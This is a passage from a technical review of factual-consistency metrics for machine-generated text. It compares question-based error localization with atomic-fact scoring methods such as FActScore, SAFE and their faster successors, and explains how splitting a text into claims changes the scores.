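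| The same: QuestEval | 3.1 | 93.9 | 30.5 |

Both metrics accepted fewer supported phrases when the question had copied an extrinsic error, as Kamoi and colleagues expected, but the size of the effect varied widely. For QAFactEval, it was large on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and almost absent on CLIFF's XSum summaries, where copying was most frequent. On GD21, both metrics rejected most supported phrases even when the question was free of errors, so inherited errors are only one cause of poor localization. The cutoffs may be another, because the cutoff with the best F1 score on GD21 evidently flagged most phrases, supported or not.

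Inherited errors do little harm to summary-level scoring, because they occur only in summaries that already contain an error. For the matchbox summary, suppose the program asks how long the speaker has been collecting the labels and what the speaker has been collecting for 15 years. Neither question has an answer in the article, so both score 0, and so does the summary. If the metric had marked only the 15 years as wrong, the summary would have scored 0.5. The inherited error lowers the score and makes the faulty summary easier to recognize, which helps to explain why Fabbri and colleagues got their best summary-level results from a generator that writes long, clumsy questions.

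### Long questions and short questions

Shorter questions copy fewer errors, but they may not identify what they are asking about. In another example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly says that heavy rain caused flash flooding in Cambridgeshire, but wrongly adds that this happened in the early hours of Friday. The article also mentions bad weather in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Three questions about the same correct word produce three results:

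- "Where was there heavy rain?" is too vague. The answering model may reasonably return "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", and the metric then rejects "Cambridgeshire".
- "Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding?" produces the right answer.
- The same question with "in the early hours of Friday" added has no answer in the article, so the metric again rejects "Cambridgeshire".

The program cannot identify the second question as the best one in advance, because the best question depends on which details are false and what else the article contains.

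To find out whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest question that was clear to someone reading the summary, the longest reasonable one, and usually some in between. They then replaced QAFactEval's generated questions with these. Short, medium and long questions all located errors about as well as the generated ones, with no significant improvement.

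Results improved significantly when each phrase was judged by its best question, chosen after the fact: the highest-scoring question for supported phrases and the lowest-scoring one for unsupported phrases. The paper concludes that a good question exists for most phrases but that there is no clear way to pick it. The experiment probably overstates how good the questions were, because choosing among several scores with the correct labels in hand would improve the results even if the scores were random.

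### Errors that no question covers

The test covered only noun phrases and names, which favored the metrics. Between 24.5 and 28.9 percent of the unsupported tokens in the three sets lay outside such phrases, so no question was directly about them. About a quarter of these tokens were verbs, and slightly more were prepositions. In a summary about a storm at a Derbyshire theme park, for example, the annotators marked "have caused", "forcing" and "to close for" as unsupported. Punctuation made up 13 to 21 percent of the missed tokens, so the share of meaningful errors that the metrics miss is somewhat smaller than a quarter.

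A wrong verb can lower the summary's score only if a question copies it. For example, one false statement from the FRANK scheme is that the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. A program might generate the question "What did the FDA reject in 2019?" The source has no answer, so the statement fails, but the metric marks "the Ebola vaccine" as the error instead of "rejected".

Filtering questions can also cause these metrics to miss errors. In the study by Kamoi and colleagues, the filter removed about 30 percent of the noun phrases and names that QAFactEval had selected. They counted those phrases as supported because the metric had not flagged them. If the filter removes right and wrong phrases equally often, QAFactEval's questions directly cover only about half of all unsupported words. QuestEval lost less than 5 percent of its phrases because it usually generates several questions for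 each one.

Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models instead. They point out that a long question and its answer together contain almost everything in the original sentence, so checking the pair is close to checking whether the source entails the sentence. Comparing two answers only adds another chance of error.

### Questions built around single relations

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest reply to this criticism. Its method, QASemConsistency, keeps the question-and-answer format but builds the questions around predicates, which are words for events, actions or states, such as "died" or "examination". Each question-and-answer pair expresses one relation between a predicate and something connected with it, such as who did it, where or why.

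1. A parser, here a model with 3 billion parameters, finds the verbs and the nouns that describe events. It generates short questions about each one, with "someone" or "something" in place of the other details. A separate language model handles statements with "is", such as "John is a musician".
2. A person or a model reads the source and decides whether it supports each pair. Nobody answers the question from the source, so there is no second answer to compare.
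3. The score for the whole text is the share of pairs that the source supports.

The paper illustrates the difference with an article about a man who died during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed he had measles, but a post-mortem could not establish whether it had killed him. The summary says he died of measles. From this, the older metric Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?" with the answer "a man", and marks the pair as unsupported. The man did die, so the metric places the error in the wrong detail. QASemConsistency separates who died, which the article supports, from how he died, which it does not. In the annotated data, 27 percent of predicates had both supported and unsupported question-answer pairs, so judging the pairs separately often matters.

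Cattan and colleagues had three trained crowd workers judge each of 3,098 question-answer pairs, taken from XSum summaries in CLIFF, machine-written biographies and answers from search engines. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the summaries, 0.78 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. The original token labels in CLIFF had a kappa of only 0.35. Judging one small statement is probably easier than deciding which words to highlight, but the training and feedback may also have helped. The workers also first marked answers that the source did not mention, which automatically labeled every pair with those answers as unsupported.

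The new labels also cast some doubt on the earlier localization test. Of 74 CLIFF summaries, 10 had no errors under the original labels but at least one unsupported pair under the new ones. Cattan and colleagues examined these 10 and found real errors in seven. In one, the summary said the United States had suspended talks meant to "broker" a ceasefire in Syria, while the source said "sustain". Some phrases that Kamoi and colleagues counted as false alarms may therefore have been real errors, although errors missing from the labels are unlikely to explain why simple word matching did better.

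GPT-4o was the best automatic detector, with a balanced accuracy of 75.7 percent on the summaries, 82.4 percent on the biographies and 79.2 percent on the search answers. MiniCheck, with only 770 million parameters, reached 70.4, 78.0 and 76.3 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the F1 scores in the earlier test because the units, labels and measures differ.

Cattan and colleagues also asked people which of two summaries of an article was more consistent, for 37 pairs of summaries. The difference in QASemConsistency scores correlated with these preferences at 0.73 when people judged the question-and-answer pairs and at 0.54 when GPT-4o did. For Q², the correlation was 0.20. On 16 pairs of biographies, Q² had the higher correlation, 0.81 against 0.71 for QASemConsistency with human judges, but 16 pairs are too few to show which method is better.

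The method removes several of the faults that Kamoi and colleagues found. Its questions use "someone" and "something" in place of details, so they rarely copy errors. It also generates separate questions about verbs and uses no filter that depends on an answering model. But errors can still enter through the answers. In one pair from the measles example, the question is who was examined and the answer is "a man who died of measles". This pair is annotated as supported, although the answer contains the false cause of death. Another error, that the examination was meant to find out how the man caught measles, appears in three pairs and so lowers the score three times.

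Very short questions can also lose the connection between details. Suppose a source says the Knicks beat the Rockets and the Lakers beat the Bucks, and a summary says the Knicks beat the Bucks. The questions "Who beat someone?" and "Who did someone beat?" have the answers "the Knicks" and "the Bucks". The source supports each question-answer pair, yet the summary is false. A person who reads the summary alongside the pairs may notice the error, but a model given only the source and one pair at a time cannot.

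Cattan and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. The method does not separate adjectives from nouns, so if a summary gets the color of a damaged red car wrong, the method also rejects the statement that the car was damaged. It also ignores relations between events, so it treats "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as equivalent. The parser makes mistakes too, with F1 scores of 75.9 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns on standard tests, so the method probably generates no questions about some relations.

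### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that better question generators and answering models could not fix localization on their own. They tested small models that predate current language models, but their argument still applies to metrics with the same design. A metric that writes questions from the summary alone and counts an unanswerable question against the phrase it asks about will mark "matchbox labels" as the error even with a perfect answering model. Newer systems such as LongSumEval and the yes-or-no method of Gilhuly and Shahzad still write their questions from the summary.

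A language model could avoid this problem by giving a fuller answer. If asked what the speaker has been collecting for 15 years, it could reply that the speaker collects matchbox labels but that the article does not say for how long. That reply would locate the error if the metric could use it. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle simple questions with false premises and that researchers now need subtler questions to test them.

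*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 500 ordinary questions from Reddit and 500 that rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished the two groups. When asked directly whether the assumptions were sound, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the ordinary questions an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84. The models had no source document, and checking an assumption against one is probably easier than checking it from memory.

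*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that checking a question's assumptions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general. In a consistency metric, an answering model that objects to sound questions would cause more false alarms. One that overlooks false assumptions would correctly accept "matchbox labels", but it would also answer "the Ebola vaccine" when asked what the FDA rejected, so the metric would miss the wrong verb.

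Questions written from the source instead of the summary would not repeat the summary's errors. *AskQE* (2025) uses this approach to check translations. It generates questions from the original sentence, answers them from both the original and the translation (translated back into the original language), and compares the answers. This suits translation because everything in the original should appear in the translation. A summary leaves out most of the source, so many questions would have no answer in it, and no question would cover a detail that the summary had added.

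Another option is to drop the questions and have a language model list the errors, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did. The four models they tested described each error in words instead of marking its exact boundaries. Their average F1 score was 0.60 when they reasoned freely and 0.55 when they followed a fixed procedure of splitting the summary into atomic facts. The best single result was 0.67.

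More recent models still have difficulty marking the exact words that are unsupported. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' marks overlapped with human ones on RAGTruth, a set of summaries and other texts written from supplied documents. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 42.9 out of 100. It found 71.1 percent of the unsupported text, but only 30.7 percent of what it marked was unsupported according to the annotators. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.8, and a 4-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues trained for the task scored 63.3. The same small model scored 84.8 when it only had to detect whether a text contained an error.

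Part of that gap comes from the labels. In an example from *Enoki* (2026), annotators marked a whole sentence although only the name "Waze" was wrong. A checker that marks just the name is more precise than the annotators but loses points under strict matching. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 6,461 texts from six kinds of task. Its F1 score was 0.498 for exact words and 0.691 for sentences, yet its marks covered at least part of 74.9 percent of the human-marked passages. GPT-5.4 then classified the passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely and attributed 64 percent of them to annotator mistakes. That figure is only a rough estimate, because Huang and Lane did not check the classification by hand.

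None of these studies repeats Kamoi and colleagues' test with a current language model both writing and answering the questions. The direct tests also used models that are no longer the strongest available, so the results don't show how well the best current systems can locate errors.

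## How atomic-fact scores are defined and computed

Atomic-fact methods split a text into short statements, check each one against a source without generating questions, and report the share that the source supports. The best-known is FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia.

### The formula and its assumptions

Let y be a response, A(y) the list of atomic facts in it and C the knowledge source. The score of the response is

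$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A(y)|} \sum_{a \in A(y)} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it does not, so f(y) is the fraction of supported facts. The FActScore of a model M is the average of f over a set of prompts X, leaving out any prompts that the model declines to answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[\, f(M_x) \;\big|\; M_x \text{ responds} \,\big]$$

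Here M_x is the model's response to prompt x. Every response has the same weight in this average, whether it contains 10 facts or 60. The score measures factual precision, not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining hard prompts. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

The definition makes three assumptions:

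1. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. In practice, two annotators disagreed over the statement that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, because he had produced a single music video.
2. All facts are equally important. A wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong film title.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia breaks this rule for the Australian politician Tim Fischer: the text of his page has him becoming ambassador to the Holy See in 2009, and a table gives 2008.

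Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. Most statements in a biography are specific and objective, and Wikipedia seldom contradicts itself. They say the method does not suit debatable subjects or sources that often contradict each other.

### Scoring one sentence

One biography in their data describes the performer Ylona Garcia. A sentence in it names three television shows she has appeared in and spells out the abbreviated title of one, ASAP. The sentence yields eight atomic facts, which a human annotator checked against Wikipedia.

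| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programs | Supported |
| One of those programs was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The title *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television program | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym* is a television program | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
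| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television program | Irrelevant |

The two facts labeled irrelevant may well be true, but they only explain unsupported claims, so anyone correcting the biography would delete them along with those claims. The published totals match only if irrelevant facts are included in the denominator, which means they lower the score just as unsupported facts do. If this sentence were the whole biography, its score would be 4/8, or 0.5. Excluding the irrelevant facts would raise it to 4/6, or 0.67.

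Each of the two unsupported appearances therefore accounts for two unsupported facts. The one confirmed show accounts for three of the four supported facts, and two of those three are not about Garcia.

### The human study

Min and colleagues first calculated FActScore entirely from human judgments. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, covering different nationalities and levels of fame, and asked three commercial systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, for a biography of each. Only PerplexityAI used a search engine.

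InstructGPT drafted the atomic facts, and human annotators revised them. Other annotators then labeled each fact. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, had passed a two-hour test and earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour. Annotation cost about four dollars per response because each response contains many facts. The shares of unsupported and irrelevant facts in the table are calculated from the published totals.

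| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported facts (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Unsupported facts | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant facts | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The agreement figures come from the tenth of the data that two people labeled, and they are not corrected for chance.

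PerplexityAI lost more points to irrelevant facts than to unsupported ones, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt. Excluding irrelevant facts from the denominator would raise its score from 71.5 to about 85 percent. Similarly, a response to a prompt about John Estes describes William Estes, a different man.

The study gave a good reason to judge units smaller than a sentence. In 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others, so any single verdict on such a sentence would be partly wrong. Accuracy was also much lower for less famous people, with ChatGPT's score falling from 80 percent for the most famous to 16 percent for the most obscure. Facts near the end of a response were less accurate than those near the beginning. All three systems are long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

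Gaps in Wikipedia probably explain why some facts about obscure people are counted as unsupported. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 such facts written by ChatGPT and found support for three. One was about a memoir that its author's Wikipedia page does not mention.

### The automatic estimator

Human annotation was too expensive for routine use, so Min and colleagues built a program to estimate the score. InstructGPT splits each sentence into facts, using worked examples in its prompt. A second model then labels each fact true or false, with no option for irrelevant facts. If that model labeled as true the statements that the two other programs are TV shows, the Garcia sentence would score 0.75 instead of 0.5.

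They tried four ways to judge a fact:

- **No evidence.** The model sees only the fact and the question "True or False?" and has to rely on what it learned in training.
- **Retrieval.** The program finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page, each up to 256 tokens long, and puts them before the fact and the question.
- **Nonparametric probability.** A different kind of model hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that token is from matching phrases in the source text. The program averages these probabilities and accepts the fact if the average is high enough.
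- **Ensemble.** The program accepts a fact only if both retrieval and nonparametric probability do.

The ensemble helps when a model's prior associations override the evidence. For example, the data includes the false statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect, but with retrieval alone, the model labeled the statement as supported, probably because of his name. The nonparametric method labeled it as unsupported.

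Min and colleagues also tested the question-and-answer format as a way to judge facts. For the true statement that Oboh is an architect, the generated question was about his job, and the answer was "Vice President", which was also correct but did not match. With retrieval, asking directly whether a fact was true worked better than this format for all three systems.

The next table compares the estimates with the human scores. The numbers in parentheses are F1 scores, which measure how well a method identifies individual unsupported facts. Inst-LLaMA is an open model with 7 billion parameters.

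| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 (52.2) | 50.0 (45.0) | 50.0 (25.7) |
| Nonparametric probability | 57.3 (70.0) | 72.0 (56.6) | 72.9 (51.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, no evidence | 49.6 (61.2) | 50.5 (52.2) | 36.8 (31.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (78.7) | 75.4 (61.9) | 71.6 (51.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA, ensemble | 41.1 (83.2) | 58.7 (70.5) | 61.6 (53.3) |
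| ChatGPT, no evidence | 82.1 (40.0) | 90.1 (25.4) | 74.8 (25.4) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (87.5) | 65.1 (80.2) | 72.3 (65.8) |
| ChatGPT, ensemble | 37.3 (86.6) | 53.6 (77.8) | 62.8 (60.8) |

### What "less than a 2% error rate" means

Min and colleagues report that the estimator has an error rate of less than 2 percent. This rate is the difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and human average scores for one system, not the share of individual facts that the estimator misjudges.

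The claim also depends on choosing the best method for each system. The Inst-LLaMA ensemble is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, and Inst-LLaMA with retrieval alone is off by 0.1 for PerplexityAI. No single method has an error below 2 points for all three systems. The Inst-LLaMA ensemble underestimates PerplexityAI's score by 9.9 points. ChatGPT with retrieval is off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but it overestimates InstructGPT's score by 5.1 points and ChatGPT's by 6.8. Someone evaluating a new model without human labels cannot tell which method will be most accurate.

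A method can also judge single facts better and still estimate the average less accurately. ChatGPT with retrieval has the highest F1 for every system, but most of its mistakes are marking unsupported facts as supported, which raises the average. The mistakes of the Inst-LLaMA ensemble, by contrast, roughly cancel out for two of the systems. In the extreme case, ChatGPT without evidence comes within 3.3 points of PerplexityAI's true score even though it finds unsupported facts no better than random guessing.

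The estimator is more convincing as a way to rank models. Both recommended methods, the Inst-LLaMA ensemble and ChatGPT with retrieval, put the three systems in the right order. Min and colleagues also ran both on 6,500 biographies by twelve models and by human writers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. No one labeled those biographies by hand, so this correlation shows only that the two methods agree.

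Min and colleagues examined 30 errors in which ChatGPT with retrieval misjudged a fact. The usual cause was missing evidence. In 70 percent of the errors, the retrieved passages neither confirmed nor contradicted the fact. For example, a checker may have to read the whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

### SAFE and web search

FActScore also rejects some true claims because it checks them against a single Wikipedia page. Zhao, Liu and colleagues give an example in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore rejects it because it is on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

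SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses Google Search instead and can therefore check answers on any subject. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into individual facts.
2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" needs the film's title.
3. The model drops facts that are irrelevant to the prompt.
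4. For each remaining fact, it writes a search query and reads the results. It does this five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

SAFE also adds recall to the score, which rewards an answer for containing enough supported facts.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FASTFACT*, count N + M model calls for FActScore and N + (3 + k)M for SAFE, where N is the number of sentences, M the number of facts and k the number of searches per fact. A biography of 8 sentences and 35 facts, about the average for ChatGPT in the human study, takes 43 calls with FActScore. With SAFE, at five searches per fact, it takes 288 calls and 175 searches.

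### What SAFE's comparison with people showed

DeepMind compared SAFE's verdicts with human labels for about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, they agreed on 72 percent. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It was about 20 times cheaper than human labeling. The researchers described its performance as superhuman, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

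The labels came from the FActScore human study, whose annotators had fact-checking experience and had passed a test, so Marcus's description of them is not quite fair. The larger problem is that they could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, the annotator's "unsupported" label and SAFE's acceptance were both correct. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore come from its access to more sources rather than from more accurate checking.

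The comparison also does not establish SAFE's overall accuracy. If the sample was typical, SAFE disagreed with the annotators and was wrong on about 7 percent of all facts (24 percent of the 28 percent in dispute). Its full error rate would also include facts on which SAFE and the annotators made the same mistake, but the sample contained only disagreements.

Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting three annotators search the whole internet. They used 786 facts from biographies and treated the annotators' majority vote as the correct label. Their method, BAFE, checks each fact against Wikipedia first and runs one web search only if Wikipedia doesn't support it.

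| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's agreement was higher here than in DeepMind's comparison, which is consistent with the difference in sources having lowered it there. BAFE did better still, with one search per fact instead of five. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results and that extra results could distract the model. They also dropped the relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' responses. The check may even do harm. Amatya and colleagues cite an argument from VeriScore's developers that it removes many verifiable claims.

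Searching Wikipedia instead of the web makes SAFE cheaper. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more factual, reports that this change had very little effect. The number of supported facts per response correlated at 0.93 with the original SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported facts at 0.82. Part of that correlation may reflect length, since long responses contain more facts of both kinds.

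### Versions that use open models

The original FActScore depends on commercial models, which cost money and which their owners can change or withdraw. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it as *OpenFActScore*, which can run on any openly available model. They tested four models as verifiers, using the facts and labels from the human study.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Average error |
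|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 18.5 |

Qwen again shows how misleading one good average can be: it was only 0.3 points off for InstructGPT but 18.9 off for PerplexityAI.

To test how well models split text into facts, Lage and Ostermann measured how closely each machine-written fact matched the nearest human-written one. Gemma and Olmo did about equally well, scoring 0.867 and 0.864 out of 1. This score may not drop when a model leaves facts out. Their final system uses Olmo to split the text, because its training data is public, and Gemma to judge the facts.

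On biographies by ten models, the final OpenFActScore system's scores correlated at over 0.99 with the original estimator's. This is again agreement between two programs, and the scores themselves differed widely. GPT-4 scored 73.1 with the original estimator using ChatGPT, 59.9 with the original estimator using Inst-LLaMA, and 50.1 with OpenFActScore. Scores from different implementations are therefore not comparable, even when they rank models in almost the same order.

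The lower scores probably come from the splitting step. Gemma's estimate for ChatGPT was slightly too high, at 60.0, when it judged human-revised facts, but only 46.5 when it judged facts produced by Olmo. The second test used biographies of different people, but these do not seem to have been harder, since the original ChatGPT-based estimator scored them higher than the first set.

Atomic-fact scores are less reliable outside biographies. On ten summaries of research papers, Min and colleagues' estimator gave a score of 73.6 percent, while human judges gave 66.2 percent. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators with degrees in the relevant fields labeled claims from a sample of 958 on scientific subjects. OpenFActScore's labels matched theirs 61 percent of the time, barely above chance (a kappa of 0.05). VeriScore's matched 69 percent of the time,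 with a kappa of 0.27.

Both numbers reflect more than the quality of the verifiers. OpenFActScore checked the claims against a survey article, while the annotators relied mainly on the same web search results as VeriScore. The annotators also agreed with each other only 72 percent of the time (kappa 0.30).

Recent evaluations often use one large open model both to split responses into facts and to check those facts. In *It's All Training* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 splits responses about 500 Wikipedia subjects and labels each fact supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The paper calculates its margins of error by resampling whole subjects instead of single facts. Errors about the same subject tend to occur together, so treating facts as independent would make the score look more precise than it is.

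### Faster versions

Much of the recent work tries to reduce the number of model calls. VeriScore skips opinions, advice and other statements that cannot be verified, but it extracts claims one sentence at a time and searches for evidence on each claim separately. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them.

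VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the response as a search query and puts all the results into one long prompt with the response. An 8-billion-parameter model then lists the claims and their verdicts in a single call. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup over VeriScore, but its average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of 4.5.

VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, and Rajendhran and colleagues mainly tested how well it reproduces that output. The correlation between their scores was 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for the average scores of twelve models. The two methods agreed less on individual claims. VeriFastScore found 66 percent of VeriScore's claims and gave them the same verdict, gave another 18 percent a different verdict, and missed 15 percent. A manual review of 401 claims from 21 responses found no invented claims, but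 VeriFastScore had missed claims in 29 percent of the responses.

Wan and colleagues' FastFact saves effort in two other ways. First, it extracts claims from long passages or from the whole response at once. This also brought the number of claims closer to the human count, because a model that sees one sentence at a time tends to repeat itself. Second, the model judges each claim as it extracts it, and the program skips the search if the verdict is definite and the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold. For the remaining claims, the program downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, instead of relying on search snippets of about 24 words.

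When the program skips the search, it accepts or rejects claims from the model's memory, so the verdict isn't based on any source. A high confidence threshold for skipping the search limits the risk of error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses FastFact with a threshold of 0.995. But a model can be confident and wrong, and the checker may have learned the same false claim that appears in the response.

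Wan and colleagues report that FastFact's verdicts matched human ones for 85.3 percent of claims, or 92.9 percent after merging labels that have the same effect on the score. For biographies, the figures were 68.7 and 87.5 percent. The annotators seem to have corrected FastFact's own list of claims, which probably raised the agreement.

The final scores, which also take the number of claims into account, averaged 0.780 for FastFact and 0.792 for the annotators. The averages are close, but FastFact scored biographies higher than the annotators did (0.677 versus 0.522) and open-ended writing lower (0.774 versus 0.889).

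*ElementCheck* compares these methods on the same human-labeled responses and proposes another, which judges simple sentences whole and checks the parts of complex ones separately. In the next table, coverage is the share of labeled sentences that received a verdict, and balanced accuracy is computed only on those sentences (50 is chance). The claim and search counts come from general questions, while coverage and balanced accuracy are averages that also include two sets of scientific answers. VeriFastScore uses its own model, and the other methods use GPT-4o-mini.

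| Method | Claims per response | Searches per response | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 28.3 | 19.6 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FastFact | 17.3 | 4.7 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 (whole sentences) | 21.3 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

SAFE's result is far below the 84.5 percent agreement that Zhao and colleagues found. Plain agreement can be high when most facts are supported and the checker accepts nearly everything, whereas balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported facts equal weight as groups. The unit of scoring also matters, because *ElementCheck* marks a sentence as refuted if any claim from it is refuted. A method that splits a response into 94 claims therefore has more chances to reject a correct sentence.

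The choice of model also affects the comparison. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised FastFact's coverage from 44.1 to 86.3 percent but hardly changed its balanced accuracy, which was 59.9 percent with Gemini.

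## What goes wrong when text is split into facts

An atomic-fact score is a fraction, and the program that splits the text into claims determines the denominator. Different splits of the same text can therefore produce different scores, even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

### One sentence, eight splits

Suppose a source contains this passage: "In May 2018, the city agreed to hire Carol Lee as museum director, but she withdrew. In May 2019, it agreed to hire Ana Ruiz for the post if the state approved the museum's budget. The state rejected the budget." A machine-written biography of Ruiz includes this sentence, in which only the year is wrong: "In May 2018, the city agreed to hire her as museum director if the state approved the museum's budget."

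The table shows eight ways to split that sentence. The verdicts are what an error-free verifier would return if it were given only the source and one claim at a time.

| Split | Claims that pass | Claims that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence left whole, name filled in | None | The full sentence about Ruiz | 0 |
| Date separated | The city agreed to hire Ruiz as museum director if the state approved the budget | The agreement with Ruiz dates from May 2018 | 0.50 |
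| Smallest units | The city agreed to hire Ruiz; the post was museum director; the agreement depended on the budget; the month was May | The year was 2018 | 0.80 |
| Pronoun kept | The city agreed to hire her if the state approved the budget; the city agreed to hire her in May 2018 | None | 1.00 |
| Condition dropped | None | Ruiz became museum director; the state approved the budget; this happened in May 2018 | 0 |
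| Claim invented | The city agreed to hire Ruiz if the state approved the budget | The agreement with Ruiz dates from May 2018; Ruiz had run a museum before | 0.33 |
| Date left out | The city agreed to hire Ruiz if the state approved the budget | None | 1.00 |
| Date repeated | The city agreed to hire Ruiz | It agreed to hire her in May 2018; it agreed to hire her as director in May 2018; the full sentence | 0.25 |

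Leaving the sentence whole and splitting it into the smallest units are both defensible, yet one gives 0 and the other 0.80. The bottom five rows show real faults. Ambiguous names, which the table leaves out, bring the number of common faults to six:

- Lost context: the claim no longer shows whom or what it is about. Here "her" allows the verifier to match a claim about Ruiz with the agreement to hire Lee.
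- Ambiguous names: filling in "Ana Ruiz" does not help if the source covers two people with that name.
- Dropped qualifiers or hedges: without its "if", a conditional agreement becomes an appointment. Dropping "reportedly" or "may" causes similar errors.
- Invented content: the splitter adds something that the text does not say. It can also hide an error by correcting it. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the example of a splitter that replaces an actor's wrong birth date with the right one, so that a false statement passes.
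- Omitted content: an error that no claim covers cannot lower the score.
- Repetition: one wrong date makes three claims fail.

People also disagree about how to split a text. It is unclear how many facts even a simple sentence like "The dog was brown and very tall" contains. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, including rules for pronouns, conditions and lists. Two people split three of the documents, and seven language models split a larger set. Agreement varied widely between the people, between the models, and between people and models. The splits differed most in how finely they divided conditions and phrases joined by "and", and the models often left conditions out. Three documents are too few to estimate human agreement reliably.

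### The same biographies with different splitters

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the splitter affects FActScore. They scored the same 6,000 machine-written biographies, released by Min and colleagues, with different splitters but the same verifier.

Most of Wanner and colleagues' splitters were prompts for a language model. One prompt came from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, and another added a grammatical analysis of each sentence. Their own prompt drew on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's account of atomic facts. For it, they split 21 example sentences by hand so that each claim gave a property of one thing or a relation between two. The last splitter, PredPatt, uses fixed rules to extract claims from a sentence's grammar, and a language model then makes the claims readable.

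| Splitter | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Claims supported by the original sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3 |
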